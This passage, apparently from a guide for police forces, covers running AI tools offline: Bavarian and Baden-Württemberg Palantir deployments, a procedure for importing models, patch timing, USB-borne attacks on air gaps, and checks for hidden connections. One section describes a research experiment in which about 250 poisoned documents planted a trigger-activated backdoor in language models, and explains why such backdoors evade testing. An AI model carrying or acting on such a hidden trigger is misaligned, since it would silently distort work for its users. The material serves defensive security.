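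Updates leave a bigger gap in code review. Adjei and Schulze asked whether an institute would review the code after every update. The ministry answered that the contract lets the police have the code examined at regular intervals, and that further reviews would depend on what the first one found. If a supplier issues an update every month and the force pays for a review every year, reviewers see one version in twelve.

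The institute had finished its review by February 2023. Bavaria's contract with Palantir ends in April 2027, and the ministry wants to extend it by a year. The ministry confirmed in November 2026 that it was keeping VeRA for now, even though North Rhine-Westphalia is replacing Palantir with the German company Celonis, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Without another review, Bavaria's police could be relying on a verdict on software five years older than the version they use.

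Bavaria's contract also lets the state terminate it immediately if Palantir violates a "no-spy" clause. That gives Palantir a strong reason to comply, but it doesn't help the police detect a violation. To detect one, the ministry relies on isolating VeRA's components from other police systems and monitoring them.

The order in which Bavaria introduced the platform is worth copying for an AI tool. Testing began in November 2022 with no real data, on systems physically separate from the live system. The police added real records in March 2023, after the code review, according to a ministry answer published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament. A force that follows this order needs a legal basis for using real records, even in a test.

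### Baden-Württemberg's promises

Baden-Württemberg chose the same software in 2025. In *Palantir Gotham*, Goll (2025) asked the state's interior ministry how it would stop the first update from leaking data after the original version had passed its review. The table compares the ministry's plans with Bavaria's arrangements.

| | Bavaria | Baden-Württemberg |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | In the State Criminal Police Office's data centre | Police-owned, in Hesse's state data centre in Wiesbaden |
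| Official claim | No physical or technical way in from outside | Data loss is "practically impossible" |
| Supplier's staff | Vetted, and accompanied on police premises | Vetted and supervised, with no access to operational data |
| Updates | Police may have the code reviewed again at intervals | Special tools check updates for backdoors and security flaws |

"Practically impossible" is the more careful claim. The ministry bases it on building security, firewalls and monitoring, which work only if somebody sets them up correctly and maintains them. The tools for checking updates are useful, but an automatic scanner mostly finds kinds of flaw that its makers already know about, and it is a much weaker test than the one Fraunhofer carried out on the original.

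The promise about supplier staff is harder to assess. Two weeks before it answered Goll, the ministry had told another group of politicians that vetted Palantir employees would have access to the technical areas they needed for development and repairs, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg. Both statements can be true if those areas contain no police records. But some faults appear only with particular records. If a search crashes on a name in one person's file, for example, the engineer will want to see that file.

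Police staff can often avoid this by recreating the fault with an invented record. If that fails, a police employee can work at the keyboard, with personal details hidden, while the engineer gives instructions. A force should decide in advance who may allow an exception when neither method works, so that nobody has to settle that question during an outage.

Bavaria promised less. It told Adjei and Schulze that Palantir's staff would get access to the systems "only to the necessary extent", which doesn't exclude the live system or the records in it. Qualified staff from the State Criminal Police Office accompany Palantir's staff. An escort is a safeguard only if they understand the commands the engineer types, so a force should also record the session and have a second person review it.

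Bavaria rules out remote maintenance. Baden-Württemberg expects to meet Palantir regularly once the platform is running, on site or remotely, to discuss problems and new requirements. If an officer shares a screen showing search results during a video call, police data leaves the building, even though the call isn't remote access.

Baden-Württemberg also has more places to check, because most of the system is outside the police's own offices. Hesse's state IT provider operates the hardware and software in Wiesbaden, and a data line connects them to a data centre in Neckarsulm run by STACKIT, the cloud business of the retail company Schwarz Group.

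The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it protects data from American legal demands. When asked how it would stop American intelligence agencies from obtaining witnesses' data, the ministry replied that even a lawful demand would fail because Palantir would have no technical means of meeting it. A supplier that hosts a model and handles readable text can't make that claim. The argument depends on Palantir's staff being unable to take records away, so their accounts and visits are the part of the system most worth checking.

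The ministry also claims that running the platform in its own data centres prevents structural dependence on the supplier, but this is doubtful. The ministry has told parliament that the software is too complex to operate without Palantir's help when problems arise, and Bavaria is extending its contract because it has no replacement.

### How to bring in a model or update

A force that keeps a tool offline has to carry each new model and update across the boundary. The example here is the interview transcription tool at Alder Falls, the invented Minnesota police department whose staff bring in updates every Monday and Thursday. The procedure has six steps:

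1. Obtain the file. An employee downloads it from the developer's own page, on a connected computer that holds no police data. Anyone can alter an open-weight model and publish the copy under a similar name.
2. Verify the signature. This shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since.
3. Scan the file for malicious software, preferably with scanners from two companies.
4. Test it on a separate machine that holds only invented data and has no connection to the police network.
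5. Carry it in on a drive kept for this purpose. The receiving computer calculates the file's hash again, to confirm that this is the file the team tested.
6. Record what came in, who brought it and how to go back to the previous version.

The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits the file. The force should get the public key separately, for example when it signs the contract, because an attacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace a key shown beside it. Some developers of open-weight models publish a hash without a signature. The force can use the hash to detect a damaged download, but an attacker who controls the page can change the hash too.

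A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. Attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds in 2019 and, early the next year, added a backdoor to an update for one of its products before the company signed it. As many as 18,000 customers installed the update. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, so a one-afternoon test would have missed it. On a properly isolated machine, the backdoor would still have been present but couldn't have contacted the attackers.

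Before scanning a model, the team should check its file format. Some older formats can include code that runs as soon as software opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of them, so it is the better choice when the developer offers a choice of formats. The download may also contain program files, which need the same scrutiny as any other software.

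On the separate machine, the team can check whether the new version still does its job and whether it tries to contact anything. According to the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, Minnesota requires agencies to test the security of every application while it is running, both before they put it into use and during major updates. The requirement includes applications the agency has bought. Alder Falls can run this test on the same machine.

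The record for one import might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Speech recognition model, version 3.2 |
| Obtained | Monday 5 April 2027, from the developer's own page |
| Signature | Valid; public key received with the contract |
| Scan | Two scanners found nothing |
| Test | 40 invented interviews: 31 errors per 1,000 words, against 34 for version 3.1 |
| Connection attempts | None in three days |
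| Carried in | Thursday 8 April 2027, by one IT employee with a second as witness |
| Way back | Version 3.1 kept on the server |

If a defence lawyer asks in 2029 which model transcribed an interview, this record and the date of the transcript will answer the question.

### Behaviour hidden inside a model

A clean malware scan can't rule out behaviour that somebody has trained into a model, such as leaving a name out of a summary. The scanner checks for known malicious code and for programs that act suspiciously, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers, and nobody can list the combinations that would cause such an omission.

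In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how little text an attacker needs to do this. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the ordinary training text. With about 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise. With 100, the attack didn't work reliably.

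The same 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and largest models in the experiment, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text. They made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Creating 250 web pages is easy, but the attacker would still need the developer to collect them and not filter them out.

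The researchers planted a simple, obvious behaviour, gibberish, and they don't know whether the same number of documents would plant a subtler one or work on much larger models. Their experiment is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model that police use.

Testing has limited value because a poisoned model passes every test that doesn't include the trigger. If the trigger is ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities (26^10), and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take nearly 4,500 years. Researchers have had some success detecting backdoors from a model's internal activity, but mainly backdoors they had planted themselves.

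A signature check catches a copy of a model that an outsider has altered, but it can't detect poisoned text that was in the developer's training data from the start. Hosted models can have the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer them. Isolation prevents a poisoned model from sending the file to anyone, though the model can still distort a summary.

For the most serious cases, a force could run the same file through a second model from another developer and investigate any differences. This could still miss a problem, because both developers may have collected the same 250 pages. The best protection is still an officer who checks the summary against the original statements.

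### Patches that can't wait for the next delivery

Isolation can bring a force into conflict with its own patching rules. Minnesota's deadlines for fixing flaws, including 7 days for critical ones, make no exception for systems without an external connection. A critical patch that waits 30 days for a monthly delivery misses its deadline by 23 days, even before anyone tests it.

Suppose testing takes two days and critical patches are equally likely to come out on any day of a 30-day month. A patch meets the deadline only if it comes out between two and seven days before the next monthly delivery. If it comes out earlier, the deadline passes before the delivery. If it comes out in the last two days, testing doesn't finish in time and the patch has to wait for the following delivery. Patches therefore arrive on time if they come out on 5 of the 30 days, and the other 83% are late.

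| Severity | Deadline | Late with monthly deliveries | Late with weekly deliveries | Late with deliveries on Mondays and Thursdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 7 days | 83% | 29% | None |
| High | 30 days | 7% | None | None |
| Medium | 60 days | None | None | None |
| Low | 90 days | None | None | None |

Patches don't arrive evenly. Microsoft publishes most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so a department with little staff time could schedule its monthly delivery for the following Friday and get most of them within three days. It would still miss the deadline for emergency patches, which fix the flaws attackers are most likely to be exploiting already.

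A department therefore needs a way to install urgent patches outside its normal schedule. Somebody has to use a connected computer to watch for security warnings, because an offline tool can't check for patches itself. That person also needs a list of every component in the tool, including the free software libraries that its developer built in. Without the list, the people who run a transcription tool may not know that a warning about a flaw in a program that reads audio files applies to them.

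The route should name a person who can authorise a delivery the same day, and a deputy for weekends. It should also allow a shorter test, perhaps two hours instead of two days, but never allow the test to be skipped. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. An hour of testing on a separate machine would probably have revealed the fault. Keeping the previous version on the server also makes a short test less risky.

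If no patch exists by the seventh day, the team can switch off the vulnerable function, for example by refusing one type of audio file, or stop using the tool. The Minnesota policy requires agencies to "remediate" flaws but doesn't define when the seven days begin. A security officer should ask the state whether a workaround counts as remediation and, until the state answers, should start the seven days on the day the supplier announces the flaw.

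### How attackers cross an air gap

Attackers have been getting into air-gapped systems for many years, mostly by having somebody carry their software in. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious software known to target air-gapped networks, and all of them used USB drives to move data in or out. Researchers have shown in laboratories that a computer can also leak data through sound or radio signals, but ESET found no case of real attackers doing so.

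That history covers only discovered attacks, so it would under-represent methods that leave fewer traces than a USB drive. The finding supports addressing USB drives first, then other methods.

A later case followed the same pattern. In 2024 ESET described a group it calls GoldenJackal, which had attacked a government organisation in an EU country between 2022 and 2024. In an earlier attack, on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, the group's software worked in a loop:

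1. It infected a computer that was connected to the internet, and waited for someone to plug in a USB drive.
2. It copied itself to the drive, disguised as a folder.
3. Someone plugged the drive into an isolated computer and opened the false folder, which started the software there.
4. The software collected information and hid it on the drive.
5. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the information went to the attackers, who could send back new programs the same way.

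Alder Falls can break the loop by using separate drives to bring files in and take results out, so that no drive makes the return journey. It can also wipe or destroy any drive that has been plugged into the offline machine before that drive touches a connected one. For small updates, it could use write-once discs. It should also block every USB device except its own registered drives, and turn off the Windows feature that automatically opens programs on a drive.

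Unlike most owners of isolated systems, police have to bring in strangers' files as part of the job. A detective has to find out what is on a seized drive, so the force can't ban unknown drives as an embassy can. It should therefore open seized devices on a separate examination machine and pass on only the extracted messages, pictures or recordings. This keeps out malware disguised as a folder, though a recording can still exploit a flaw in the program that plays it.

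A small police department is much more likely to lose data through a mislaid drive than to a group like GoldenJackal, which spies on governments and has little interest in burglary files. In Minnesota, an agency that loses a drive containing criminal justice information (CJI) must report it to the state as a security incident within 24 hours.

### Checking that the tool is offline

A network diagram shows only the tool's intended connections. To check the actual ones, a security team can record the tool's traffic, try to make connections, search for wireless devices and review the supplier's accounts. The supplier can help but shouldn't carry out the checks itself. At Alder Falls, the neighbouring department's security officer could do the checks in return for the same favour.

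**Recording traffic at the boundary.** The team copies all traffic between the tool's part of the network and the rest, and lists each address the tool contacts. The approved list for the transcription tool has one destination, the records system, so any other address needs an explanation. The recording has to run long enough to catch infrequent connections. If the software checks its licence every 30 days, a week of recording has a 23% chance of catching the check, while five weeks are certain to catch it.

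A recording of network traffic captures only what passes the point where the team records it. It misses traffic sent through a mobile modem plugged into the server. It can also miss data that leaves through another system the tool is allowed to contact, for example if the tool sends reports to an internal mail server that forwards them to the supplier. The team should check what those systems do with the data they receive.

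To check that the tool is offline, the team tries to open a website, send an email and reach the supplier's update address from the tool's own server. All three attempts should fail. The team should then repeat them using IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, because administrators sometimes write firewall rules only for the older system.

Domain name lookups need a separate test because they can carry data out even when every website is blocked. The department registers a domain, asks the server to look up an invented name under it, and checks whether the request appears in the domain's query logs. If it does, data can leave the server this way. The backdoor in SolarWinds' software used such lookups to contact the attackers.

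The team should also try to connect from outside the network, and run the same tests from an officer's computer with the chat window open, because the browser may have connections that the server lacks. All these tests cover only the destinations that the testers think of, so a firewall that blocks 50 test sites may still allow an address that an engineer opened during a repair. The team can find such an address by reading the firewall's rules line by line, though this is tedious.

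**Searching for wireless devices.** The team opens the server's case to look for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile network hardware, then scans the room for radio signals. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small second computer with its own network socket, which lets an administrator restart the machine remotely. It works even when the server is switched off, and people often overlook it. Printers and air-conditioning units in the same room may have their own modems, so the team should check that they are not connected to the tool.

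A radio scan finds only devices that transmit while the scan is running. It will miss a modem that switches on for a minute each night, so somebody also has to look inside the case. If nobody needs the wireless hardware, removing it is safer than turning it off in the settings, because an update can turn it on again.

To review supplier accounts, the team lists every account on the tool, the server, the database and the firewall, and compares the names with the supplier's current staff. For each account, the team checks what it can open, when somebody last used it and during which supplier visit. A login on a day when no engineer signed in at reception needs an explanation. Baden-Württemberg plans a separate log of who accessed which data and when, which would make it possible to compare logins with visits.

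This review misses people who use somebody else's account. If three engineers share one login, the list shows one name. An engineer may also use an administrator's account to avoid waiting for a new one, and the log will then show a police employee. Automatic accounts, which programs use to connect to each other, are easy to overlook because they belong to no one. The simplest remedy is to keep supplier accounts disabled and enable each one only during a visit.

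The next table sets five hidden routes against the four checks.

| Hidden route | Recorded traffic | Test connections | Wireless search | Account review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check every 30 days | Finds it after a month | Finds it only if the team tries that address | Misses it | Misses it |
| Name lookups that reach the internet | Finds them if the tool makes any | Finds them | Misses them | Misses them |
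| Mobile modem in the server | Misses it | May find it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Former engineer's account | Finds it only if someone uses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| USB drive carried in and out | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The attacks in ESET's review used USB drives, which the other checks don't detect. To find them, the team needs to compare the import log with the server's own list of the devices that people have plugged into it. A drive that is on the server's list but not in the log came in without going through the import procedure.

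Any change can make a test result out of date, so the team should repeat the quick tests after each update and each visit by an engineer, and the full set at least once a year. It can also leave a permanent alarm at the network boundary. This takes little effort because an offline tool should produce no outside traffic, so a single unexpected request is enough to raise the alarm, whereas a leak from a connected tool may be one request among thousands.

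If a check finds a route that nobody approved, the team should save the logs before closing it, or it may never learn what went out. Minnesota counts unusual network activity as a security incident, so the 24-hour deadline for telling the state also applies. Many of these routes turn out to come from a forgotten update service, not an intruder, but the department still has to find out what the service sent.
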